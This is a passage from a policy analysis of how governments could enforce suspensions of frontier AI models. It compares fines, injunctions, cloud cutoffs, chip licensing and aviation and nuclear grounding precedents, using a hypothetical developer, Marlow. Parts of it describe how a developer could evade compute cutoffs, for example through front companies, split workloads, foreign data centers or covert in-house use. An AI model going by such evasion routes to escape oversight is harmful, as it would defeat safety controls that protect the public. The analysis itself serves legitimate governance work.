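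The case is an imperfect guide, because the Pentagon was acting partly as a customer, and courts let the government choose its suppliers more freely than they let it close a business. It also may not be over, because on October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December, so the designation remains in force.

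The FRONTIER Act would send every ordinary challenge to Washington, where this precedent binds the district court. That would prevent conflicting rulings like the two Anthropic received, but a developer could not try another court if the first was too deferential. The exception for constitutional claims does not require suing in Washington, so a company challenging the Act itself could probably sue where it is based.

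### Procedural rights in the European Union

Article 94 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights that EU product safety law gives to manufacturers. Before the European Commission restricts or recalls a model, it must tell the provider and allow at least 10 working days for a reply. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Each decision must state its exact grounds and how to challenge it. The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum notice period, so a provider in a case of ordinary urgency is guaranteed more time in Europe.

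A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a measure, normally within two months. Article 93 lets the Commission only "request" a recall, but a provider could probably challenge that request too, because ignoring it risks a fine. The Commission might argue that nobody can sue over a request. EU judges have wider powers over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

As under the FRONTIER Act, suing does not automatically suspend the measure, but the court can order a pause if the provider has a plausible case and urgently needs protection from serious, irreparable harm. EU judges have usually treated financial losses as reparable, so Marlow would probably have to show that the recall threatened its survival.

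## Sanctions short of revocation

A regulator whose only sanction is revoking a license will rarely use it, because few breaches justify closing a product that millions of people use. Companies know this, so they have little reason to worry about minor breaches. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators need a graded set of responses, which they drew as an "enforcement pyramid".

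### The enforcement pyramid

The wide base of the pyramid is persuasion, which a regulator uses most often. Above it come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and license suspension, with revocation at the narrow top. The regulator starts at the base, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when the company improves.

The threat of revocation makes the lower steps work, even if the regulator rarely revokes a license. Suppose a regulator advises Marlow to hire more security staff. Marlow will probably agree, because it could be fined for refusing and lose its license if it still refused. Without suspension and revocation, Marlow could simply compare the fine with the cost of the staff. The middle steps matter too, because they show Marlow that the regulator acts on its warnings.

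The enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator starts with mild sanctions and moves to harsher ones if those fail, depends on the regulator having time to escalate. If the model Marlow 4 is helping people make a virus, officials shouldn't begin with a warning letter. A gradual approach suits problems such as weak security, late reports and careless testing, which a company can usually fix before anyone gets hurt.

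### The steps for a frontier developer

Suppose an auditor finds that too many Marlow employees can copy the weights of Marlow 4. Under a full licensing law, a regulator could respond in this order:

1. It asks Marlow to cut the number of employees with access.
2. It orders an extra assessment to check whether Marlow has done so.
3. It adds a condition to the license, such as requiring two people to approve each copy.
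4. It fines Marlow for breaking the condition.
5. It asks a court for an injunction, which is an order to comply.
6. It suspends part of the license, for example by stopping Marlow from releasing new versions.
7. It revokes the license.

The FRONTIER Act has detailed rules for the lowest two steps. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a very large developer has 14 days after receiving an audit report to tell the auditor how it will respond, and the auditor has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. By day 30 the developer must send Commerce that opinion and publish a redacted copy of the audit. Publication is itself a mild sanction, because customers and insurers can read about the weakness. Commerce can also require an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether the developer made the corrections.

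The next steps are much weaker. The bill lists the breaches for which a very large developer could be fined up to $1 million a day, including failing to hire an auditor, denying it access and missing a report. The list doesn't include refusing to make a recommended correction or breaking Commerce's future rules on mandatory corrections. If Marlow reported on time that it would do nothing about the weights, it would probably owe no fine.

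Commerce could try to get around this by requiring each developer's published safety framework to include a promise to carry out its auditor's corrections. Commerce sets the minimum requirements for these frameworks, and large developers would have to follow their own. Breaking one could also cost up to $1 million a day.

The list also seems to contain a numbering mistake. It includes a subsection that puts no duty on developers and only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports. It omits the next subsection, on keeping audit records.

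A bigger problem is that the FRONTIER Act's steps don't lead to a suspension. However many fines Marlow ignores, they can't justify an emergency order. Under a licensing law, its refusal to comply at one step can justify the next.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act, a trivial violation doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The same grace period covers any "technical defect that results in a violation", whether or not the defect is minor. If Marlow's shutdown tool failed during an emergency because of a software bug, Marlow could repair it within 30 days and argue that it had never broken the law. The drafters should limit the grace period to defects found in testing.

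### How large the fines are

In May 2026, Anthropic said its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. The table compares the maximum fines with that revenue.

| Law and breach | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic would take to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, any violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
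| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 34 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, audit and reporting duties | $1 million a day | 11 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, general duties | $2 million a day | 22 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $10 million a day | just under 2 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency order | $20 million a day | nearly 4 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly turnover, or €15 million if higher | 11 days |

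The $10 million fine is about 8 percent of Anthropic's revenue for one day, and the $20 million fine is about 16 percent. The $20 million maximum also applies to a company that obeys a shutdown order but fails to preserve the weights or to notify users as far as practicable.

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and its maximum fine depends on the severity of the violation (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and New York's RAISE Act both allow larger fines for repeat violations. All three laws punish false statements, failure to report incidents, and a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Illinois also punishes failure to hire an outside auditor. New York's penalties take effect in January 2027, and Illinois does not require frameworks or audits until 2028.

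Lawmakers in California and New York started with much higher figures. Amendments to California's bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) shows that New York's original 2025 act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and provided for injunctions. The legislature has since replaced it with the section in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), which has the lower amounts and no injunction clause. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that the governor pressed for the reduction. It calls the remaining stakes "modest". In Illinois, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said at the signing that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

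Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a breach counts as a separate violation, so its $1 million fines could add up to $365 million over a year. The state penalty sections don't count days separately, so the same breach might cost $1 million.

The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law target all three of these statutes, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. In exchange, state attorneys general could sign up to enforce the federal audit and reporting rules and collect up to $1 million a day, though a suit by the US Attorney General would take priority over theirs. Only the US Attorney General could sue over emergency orders, so if that official declined, nobody could collect the $10 million a day.

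A percentage fine like the EU's is harder for a large company to ignore. For a company with $47 billion in turnover, 3 percent is $1.41 billion, equal to 141 days of the FRONTIER Act's highest fine of $10 million a day. For Alphabet, Google's parent, which had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, the EU maximum would be over $10 billion, while $10 million would be about 1 percent of a day's revenue. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. But the EU uses the previous financial year's turnover, so a company whose revenue has since doubled would face a maximum of only 1.5 percent of its current revenue.

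### When a fine is only a price

The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centers in Israel that began fining parents who collected their children late. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), they reported that lateness almost doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as a fee for extra child care.

Marlow could treat a fine for defying a halt order in the same way. In the earlier example, a halt costs Marlow $20 million a day. If it ignored the order and paid the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million a day, it would save $10 million a day, or $1.35 billion over a 135-day halt. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it would break even.

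Leaving aside other consequences, a company of Anthropic's size would save money by defying a FRONTIER Act order if obeying it would cost more than about 8 percent of revenue, or 16 percent under the AI Kill Switch Act. Halting a company's best-selling model could well cost more than either percentage, although some customers would switch to its older models and the company would save the cost of running the halted one.

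The government might get around the cap by counting violations separately. The FRONTIER Act's limit applies "per violation", and the bill doesn't say how to count violations, so the Attorney General could argue that Marlow broke the order once through its app and again through its service for businesses. A minimum fine would be clearer. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* describes a bill that would fine developers at least $1 million a day for skipping mandatory federal evaluations, although that minimum is low for the largest companies.

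A fine that a developer can choose to pay instead of complying is tolerable for late paperwork. If Marlow pays $1 million to file a report a day late, the public probably loses little. But officials issue a halt order because they believe the model could kill people, and no payment to the Treasury would make it acceptable for Marlow to keep running it.

### Injunctions and prison

An injunction is useful against a company that would rather pay a penalty than comply. If a developer violates an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, or is about to, the Attorney General can ask the federal court in Washington to order compliance. Courts normally require proof that the harm would be irreparable and that money could not make up for it. The bill removes both requirements and says the court "shall" issue the injunction once the government proves the violation.

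Marlow would then be defying a judge as well as the Commerce Department. A judge can hold a company in contempt, fine it a growing amount each day until it obeys, and jail company officials who could comply but refuse. The bill's $10 million cap applies to the civil penalty but probably not to contempt fines. If $20 million a day didn't persuade Marlow to switch off the model, the judge could raise the fine to $100 million a day.

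The FRONTIER Act also makes willful violation of an emergency order a crime, with up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The prison term matters far more than the fine, which shareholders can absorb. The offense covers anyone who willfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation, so a chief executive who told engineers to keep the model running could go to prison. Engineers who received such an instruction would also have a strong personal reason to refuse.

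Prosecutors would have to prove willfulness beyond a reasonable doubt. That should protect an engineer who honestly thought that Marlow Mini was not a derived model. It would give less protection to an executive who believes that a provisional order is unlawful, because the executive would have to obey the order first and challenge it later.

The AI Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty. The Secretary of Homeland Security could refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could sue for "appropriate relief". That would presumably include an injunction, but the bill doesn't drop the usual requirement to prove irreparable harm.

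A constitutional challenge could also delay payment of its fines for years. The Secretary, not a court, would impose them after offering the company a hearing, so a fined company would almost certainly cite the *Jarkesy* decision and demand a jury trial. The government might win, because the Supreme Court still lets agencies decide some regulatory cases themselves.

### Breaches that nobody detects

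A fine can punish only a breach that somebody discovers. The standard condition for deterrence, which economists usually trace to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, is

d × F > G

where d is the chance of detection, F is the fine and G is what the company gains from the breach.

Suppose Marlow fakes a month of safety tests to release its Marlow 5 model 30 days early. If each day is worth $20 million, it gains $600 million. If the chance of detection is 25 percent, the fine has to exceed $2.4 billion to make the fraud unprofitable on average.

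No law in the table allows a penalty close to what would be needed to deter the fraud. If a false post-assessment report stood for a year under the FRONTIER Act and each day counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $365 million, so the fraud would be profitable even if detection were certain. California could collect $1 million. If Marlow's yearly revenue is $7.3 billion, the EU maximum is $219 million.

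A suspension of more than 120 days would be enough, because at $20 million a day it would cost Marlow more than $2.4 billion. This is a strong reason to let regulators suspend a license for dishonesty.

Regulators can also raise the chance of detection. If it rises to 75 percent, the necessary fine falls from $2.4 billion to $800 million. Having independent testers repeat some of a developer's tests without warning would probably achieve more than a large increase in the maximum fine, particularly since courts and agencies often impose much less than the maximum.

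A startup worth $500 million can't pay a $2.4 billion fine, so raising the fine beyond what the company owns adds no deterrence. Larger fines also give companies more reason to hide their mistakes. To counter this, the AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary, when setting a fine, to consider good-faith efforts to comply and whether the company reported the violation itself. The FRONTIER Act lists no factors.

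Detection matters most for internal use, which outsiders rarely see. If the chance of catching Marlow's engineers secretly using Marlow 5 is only 10 percent, the FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day has an expected cost of $1 million a day.

Protecting employees who report violations raises the chance of detection. The Illinois law bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety incidents who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

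The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to Commerce in confidence, but it would not protect employees fired for doing so. Obernolte has a separate bill for that, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Lieu cosponsors. It has been in a House committee since May 2025, and Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the committee had not yet held a session to amend the bill and vote on it.

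## Cutting off computing power to enforce a suspension

A suspended developer that keeps its weights can restart the model if it is willing to risk a penalty. But it needs chips to run the model, and many developers rent theirs. A regulator could therefore have the company that owns the chips cut off the developer's access.

### How many chips a suspended developer needs

Marlow's earlier training run used 3 × 10^26 operations over 90 days. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^21 in that time, so Marlow would need roughly 100,000 of them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give a similar figure for frontier developers in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They also note that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules about them would affect little else.

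Few companies can afford a data center large enough to train a frontier model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a concentrated market in which developers often rent computing power from large providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. To cut off a suspended developer, a regulator would therefore need to contact only a few companies.

Running a model for the public also takes a lot of chips. One copy of Marlow 4 is two terabytes, which fills the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If each copy can serve 200 people at once, serving a million at once takes 125,000 chips. Marlow couldn't quietly replace that capacity after a cutoff.

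Marlow's own engineers might need only one copy of the model. At $3 per chip per hour, the 25 chips to run it would cost $1,800 a day, which almost any company could afford. A cutoff would therefore work well against a developer that defies an order by continuing to offer its model or to train, but poorly against one that secretly uses its model in-house. It would do even less to stop the use of published weights, which other people can run on their own chips.

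### A duty to know the customer and cut it off

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out large amounts of computing power have duties similar to those of banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious ones. A provider would check a customer's identity, directors and owners, watch for unexpected changes in use, report high-risk customers to the government and refuse service to those the government bars.

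The scheme would apply above a set number of total operations. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's total without reading its code or data. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can shut off rented computing power at any time, while exported chips cannot be recalled.

Heim and colleagues would have compute providers secure models, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules. As enforcers, providers could refuse to run an unlicensed model or disable one that breaks the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding.

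Suppose Marlow rents its chips from a cloud company called Halden. After receiving a suspension notice, Halden would block Marlow from starting new work and shut down any running copies of Marlow 4. It should leave Marlow's stored files alone, because deleting them could destroy the weights and the evidence about them. It should also keep Marlow's security systems running, because shutting them down might make the weights easier to steal.

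Cutting off computing power is simple if the order covers everything Marlow does, but harder if it covers only Marlow 4 and Marlow also sells an older model. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell training from running a model and measure how much computing each uses. Providers can't check finer details without access to the customer's code and data, so Halden might not know which model was running. It could cut Marlow's chips by the share that Marlow 4 had been using, but Marlow could then drop the older model and run Marlow 4 on the remaining chips. To detect this, Halden would need Marlow's permission to look inside its systems, or a government inspector with the power to do so.

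The threshold causes another problem because Egan and Heim designed it to find companies training very large models, and their proposal doesn't cover the computing used to run models. A group of 25 chips would take more than 300 years to perform 10^26 operations. A regulator that has suspended Marlow already knows the company's name, so the duty to refuse a suspended developer should apply to any rental, however small.

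Marlow might then rent computing power through a front company. Egan and Heim propose that providers identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. If five Marlow engineers each owned 20 percent of a new company, none would meet the ownership test, and Halden would have to work out who controlled the company. Marlow could also spread its work across several providers, much as bank customers split large cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit until Congress made that a crime. Cloud companies could detect the split work by comparing their records, although US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share.

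According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements in the banking rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. A law on cloud companies would need inspections and penalties from the start, because regulators may suspend a frontier model only once in several years, and by then it would be too late to discover that nobody has kept proper records.

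### US rules on cloud customers

As of early December 2026, no known US rule requires a cloud company to cut off an American AI developer because the government has suspended its model. Existing rules and proposals mostly concern foreign customers.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, the rule would also cover their foreign resellers and was meant to stop foreign attackers from using US clouds, including to train large models. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Even if Commerce finished the rule, it would not cover Marlow, which is an American company. But Halden would have to ask every customer where it was based, which would at least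 give it a list of customers and their locations.

Export controls reach cloud services only indirectly, because Commerce does not count cloud computing as an export. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which covered model weights, also placed some restrictions on cloud services, but Commerce announced its repeal in May 2025 and stopped enforcing it. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* concludes that after a formal repeal no export control would restrict renting out computing power. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and the old rule was still legally in effect, though unenforced.

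Other guidance that Commerce issued in 2025 applies to suppliers to cloud companies. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says suppliers may need a license to provide a cloud company with advanced chips or support if they know these will help train models for customers based in China and certain other countries.

Two bills would go further. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require licenses for remote use of controlled chips. The House passed it 369–22 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it will lapse with this Congress unless the Senate acts. The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). Voluntary reports are useful for catching a Chinese military buyer behind a front company, but they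 would not oblige Halden to act against Marlow.

Without a new law, the government might try the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct industry for national defense. The memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that officials could in theory allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet licensing conditions. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the pandemic the government used the Act to get more masks and ventilators made. Using the Act to stop a company from working would be much bolder. The renewal in force when the memo appeared ran only to September 2025, so any order after that would depend on Congress extending the Act.

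### Whether a halt order binds the cloud company

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act does not mention cloud companies. An order would still bind those that resell Marlow 4, because they knowingly act "in concert or participation" with Marlow. Halden only rents out chips, so it could argue that it is no more involved than the power company.

The phrase closely follows the federal court rule on injunctions, and judges have disagreed about whom that rule binds. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), an appeals court in Chicago held that the operator of a review website did not have to obey an order against people who had posted defamatory comments there, because it had done nothing to help them since the order. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a federal judge in New York held that an order against a music piracy site bound the internet company Cloudflare, because it knew of the order and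 was still providing the services that connected users to the site.

Halden looks more like Cloudflare, because every answer Marlow gives requires new computation on Halden's chips. A court would therefore probably hold Halden to the order if Halden knew its chips were running Marlow 4.

Halden might not know that, or even that an order exists. Commerce doesn't have to publish a provisional order, and Marlow has no reason to pass it on. Commerce could solve this by sending a copy to every company that rents chips to Marlow. But the clause doesn't require Halden to investigate, so if Marlow says it has switched the model off, Halden can go on renting it chips until somebody discovers that it hasn't.

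Once warned, Halden may cut off more than the order requires. Anyone bound by an order who defies it faces a fine of up to $10 million a day and possible prison time. If Halden earns $5 million a day from Marlow, its lawyers will probably tell it to cut off everything, including the older model that the order allows. The bill offers an expedited hearing only to the developer, so Halden would have no formal way to ask what it must do. The Secretary should be able to name cloud companies in an order and state exactly what each must turn off. The bill should also protect the companies from breach-of-contract claims when they comply.

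### Chips that need a license to run

Cutting off rented chips depends on a cooperative owner. A different approach, which researchers call offline licensing, would build the license into the chip.

In a simple version, a government agency signs a license, a short digital file that names a chip and an expiry date. The chip checks the signature, compares the date with its internal clock and works only until the license runs out. The scheme is called offline because the chip doesn't have to contact the agency while it works. To suspend Marlow, the agency stops sending new licenses.

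The length of a chip's license determines how soon revoking it takes effect. If Marlow's chips all receive 30-day licenses on day 0 and the agency revokes them on day 10, the chips keep working until day 30. With 24-hour licenses, they would stop by day 11.

Short licenses are also risky because a breakdown at the agency would stop everyone's chips. Suppose 20 developers rely on the system, their licenses expire at evenly spaced times, and each would lose $20 million a day if all its chips stopped. Suppose also that Marlow 4 really is dangerous and would cause $1 billion of harm, spread evenly over 30 days.

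| | 30-day licenses | 24-hour licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow's chips stop after a day-10 revocation | Day 30 | Day 11 at the latest |
| Harm during the delay | $667 million | Up to $33 million |
| Developers' losses from a three-day breakdown | $60 million | $1 billion |

During the breakdown, a tenth of the 30-day licenses would expire, and the affected chips would stand idle for a day and a half on average. With 24-hour licenses, every chip would stop within a day. In this example, the short license is better only if such breakdowns are rarer than dangerous models. If the possible harm were $100 billion, the 20-day delay would cost $67 billion, and the short license would be better despite almost any number of breakdowns.

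Renewing early doesn't remove the conflict. If chips collect a new seven-day license every day, they can survive a six-day breakdown, but a suspended developer can also keep running for at least six days. It would be better to vary the terms, for example by moving Marlow to 24-hour licenses when the agency opens an investigation and leaving other developers on 30-day ones. The change would take effect only as Marlow's existing licenses ran out, so the agency would have to make it early.

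In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more elaborate chip. A second processor, sealed in the same tamper-proof case, would monitor everything going in and out and enforce rules that its controllers could update. It could require a license only for very large computations. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

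Chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working, although the system's controllers could shorten the interval. Three months would be too long for the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders, because an order could lapse before Marlow's chips needed another update.

No company is known to sell an AI chip that needs a government license to run. Manufacturers do sell chips with "confidential computing", which encrypts data while the chip is working on it, and Petrie and colleagues expect demand for such security features to help pay for the rest of their design. They are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security. O'Gara and colleagues present licensing as an option for the future and call for more research on how to stop wealthy attackers, including governments, from tampering with the hardware.

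Chips already in data centers would not have the lock. If Marlow owned 100,000 of them, it could keep using them even if the agency withheld every license. The scheme would begin to work only as developers replaced their old chips, which could take years.

A thief could use the agency's signing key to issue licenses to Marlow, and a saboteur who disabled the system could stop most of the industry. Officials could also abuse the key, more easily than the shutdown powers that worry Adam Thierer, because they would not need any company's engineers to carry out the order. Petrie and colleagues suggest that control could be shared, even among several countries. Requiring two of three separate bodies to approve each license would make theft and abuse harder, and the system would still work if one body's computers failed.

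### Where a cutoff fails

Some developers, such as Google and Meta, train models on their own chips in their own data centers, so no outside company can cut them off. Egan and Heim suggest that large companies could monitor and record their in-house computing as a cloud provider would. That would give inspectors better records, but the company would still be enforcing a suspension order against itself. Chip licenses would work regardless of who owned the chips, which is the best reason to develop such licenses despite their dangers.

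Even a separate cloud company may not be neutral. Google, like Amazon, invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, while selling rival models. If a cloud company had invested in Marlow, enforcing a suspension would reduce its rental income and the value of its stake, so it might look for reasons to delay. A cloud company that competed with Marlow could gain Marlow's customers and might be slow to reconnect it afterwards. The law should therefore leave the decision to suspend with the regulator and set deadlines for both disconnecting and reconnecting the developer.

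A cutoff can also hurt people who have broken no rule. If Halden can't cut off one Marlow product without the others, a hospital that schedules appointments with the older model loses it too. If Halden lets customers run Marlow 4 inside their own accounts, it would have to find and interrupt their work. Officials should ask Marlow to shut the model down first and turn to Halden only if Marlow refuses or fails.

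Marlow could also move its work to a data center abroad. A US order would bind a foreign company that knowingly helped Marlow, but an American court would struggle to enforce the order if that company had no US property. For this reason, Heim and colleagues consider international agreement essential.

The US has some leverage over foreign data centers that want American chips, because it can attach conditions to the export license. Baker McKenzie describes license requirements that the buyer screen its customers and block remote access by prohibited users. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to transfer models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without the Commerce Department's approval. Commerce could also require buyers to promise to cut off any developer that the US has suspended.

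This leverage varies by country. Since July 2026, the United Arab Emirates has had easier access to US technology under a rule that limits advanced AI chips to approved companies (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026), and the US government can withdraw that approval. Commerce could have sought similar promises everywhere under a draft rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports to any country, but it withdrew the draft in March (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). Commerce has no conditions to enforce where exports don't need a license. Where they do, it can block new shipments to a disobedient data center, but the chips already there will keep running Marlow 4.

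## Aircraft groundings and nuclear shutdown orders as precedents

Two US regulators have long experience stopping dangerous machines that people depend on. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground every aircraft of a type within hours, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor shut down before its owner gets a hearing. Mark and Scher suggest both agencies as models for approving AI systems before release. The agencies' record of withdrawing approval is at least as useful, because it shows what officials do when the evidence is incomplete and the owner objects.

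### The FAA's powers

Aircraft manufacturers need a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, and airlines and pilots need their own certificates. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the FAA may suspend or revoke any of these if it finds after an investigation that safety and the public interest require doing so. It doesn't have to prove that the holder broke a rule. Normally it must let the holder respond first, and an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that investigates accidents, puts the order on hold.

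In an emergency, the FAA's order takes effect at once. The certificate holder then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency, and the board has five days to rule. It must decide the whole appeal within 60 days, and it isn't bound by the FAA's findings of fact.

An outside review within a week would be a big improvement on the FRONTIER Act, under which the Commerce Department reviews its own order and may take until day 40. But the reviewer must also be able to examine the evidence. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, a trade-press account of the early reviews of FAA emergency orders, reported that none of the first 24 pilots who sought review had an order put on hold. The judges had to accept the FAA's allegations as true. Under that rule, Marlow could argue that the virus finding did not justify an emergency order, but not that the lab had tested the wrong model.

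The FAA can also issue airworthiness directives and emergency orders. An airworthiness directive is a binding rule that requires the owners of an aircraft type to make specified inspections or repairs before they fly again. In an emergency, the FAA can issue one without public comment. An emergency order can ban flights outright. Challenges to either go to a federal appeals court, so the NTSB's five-day review doesn't apply. The FAA has used these tools for all its recent groundings.

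### The DC-10 and the 737 MAX

On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The FAA first ordered inspections and let planes that passed return to service. Inspectors then found more cracks in the structures that hold the engines. On June 5 a federal judge, ruling in a suit by a passengers' group, ordered the FAA to ground the DC-10. The next day the agency suspended the model's type certificate, grounding all 138 US-registered planes.

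Investigators traced the crack to a shortcut by airline mechanics, who had been removing the engine and its mounting in one piece with a forklift, which damaged the mounting. The certificate belonged to the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, which had not caused the damage, although investigators also criticized the aircraft's design. The FAA restored the certificate on July 13, after 37 days, with new rules on inspection and maintenance.

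The FAA was much slower with the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the type could have about 15 more fatal crashes over decades of flying by a much larger fleet. Because the estimate covered such a long period, officials could believe that the repair would arrive before the next crash.

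An Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the type the next day, and the European Union and Britain followed on March 12. That evening the FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the MAX on the morning of March 13, and the United States did so that afternoon, citing satellite data that showed the plane had moved in similar ways to a Lion Air MAX that crashed in October 2018. The FAA let the MAX fly again 20 months later, on November 18, 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and airlines had agreed to new training and wiring changes. Boeing put its direct costs at about $20 billion.

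Two later groundings came faster. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 planes the next day and approved an inspection procedure 18 days after that. In November 2025 a UPS MD-11 cargo plane lost its left engine during takeoff from Louisville and crashed, killing 15 people. UPS and FedEx parked their MD-11s three days later on Boeing's advice, and the FAA made the grounding compulsory the following day. The MD-11 is derived from the DC-10, and within a week the FAA had extended the order to the few DC-10s still flying. The FRONTIER Act also extends a suspension automatically to related models, but only to those made from the suspended one, whereas the FAA extended its order to an earlier plane.

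### The NRC's immediate orders

The NRC can order a license holder to do almost anything safety requires, including closing a plant. Under the current rule, eCFR's *Orders*, it may issue an order because of a violation or "potentially hazardous conditions". The license holder normally has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing. The NRC can make the order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it or if a violation was willful.

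The owner can then ask a presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect by arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and not on adequate evidence. The NRC's staff must persuade the officer that the evidence is adequate. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) quotes one of the agency's licensing boards, which defined adequate evidence as "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant)". A court could borrow that definition for hearings under the FRONTIER Act.

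The NRC officer generally rules within 15 days and can hear live witnesses and allow cross-examination, so an owner can challenge the facts, which the pilots in AVweb's account could not do. But the officer can't pause the order in the meantime, and a ruling for the owner has no effect until the commissioners have reviewed it. A good procedure for AI would combine the NTSB's independence and five-day deadline with the NRC's use of live witnesses and cross-examination.

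### Five reactors and an arithmetic error

On March 13, 1979, the NRC ordered five eastern reactors to shut down: Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and two at Surry in Virginia. Nothing had broken, but the engineering firm Stone & Webster had calculated earthquake loads on safety-related pipes with a computer program that wrongly allowed loads in opposite directions to cancel out. In the Surry orders, the NRC's head of reactor regulation explained the error (Denton, 1979).

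If horizontal shaking put a load of 10 units on a pipe and vertical shaking put 8 units on it in the opposite direction, the program would give a total of 2. But the two loads may not peak at the same moment, so engineers can't count on one to offset the other. A standard method, the square root of the sum of the squares, gives about 13.

The NRC learned the cause at a meeting on March 8. Its staff checked designs at Stone & Webster's offices from March 10 to 12, and the agency issued the shutdown orders on March 13. Surry 1 had 48 hours to reach a cold shutdown. Two of the five reactors were already shut down, Beaver Valley by its owner on March 9 and Surry 2 for repairs. Before restarting, the owners had to recalculate the loads with a correct program and fix any pipe that failed the new calculations.

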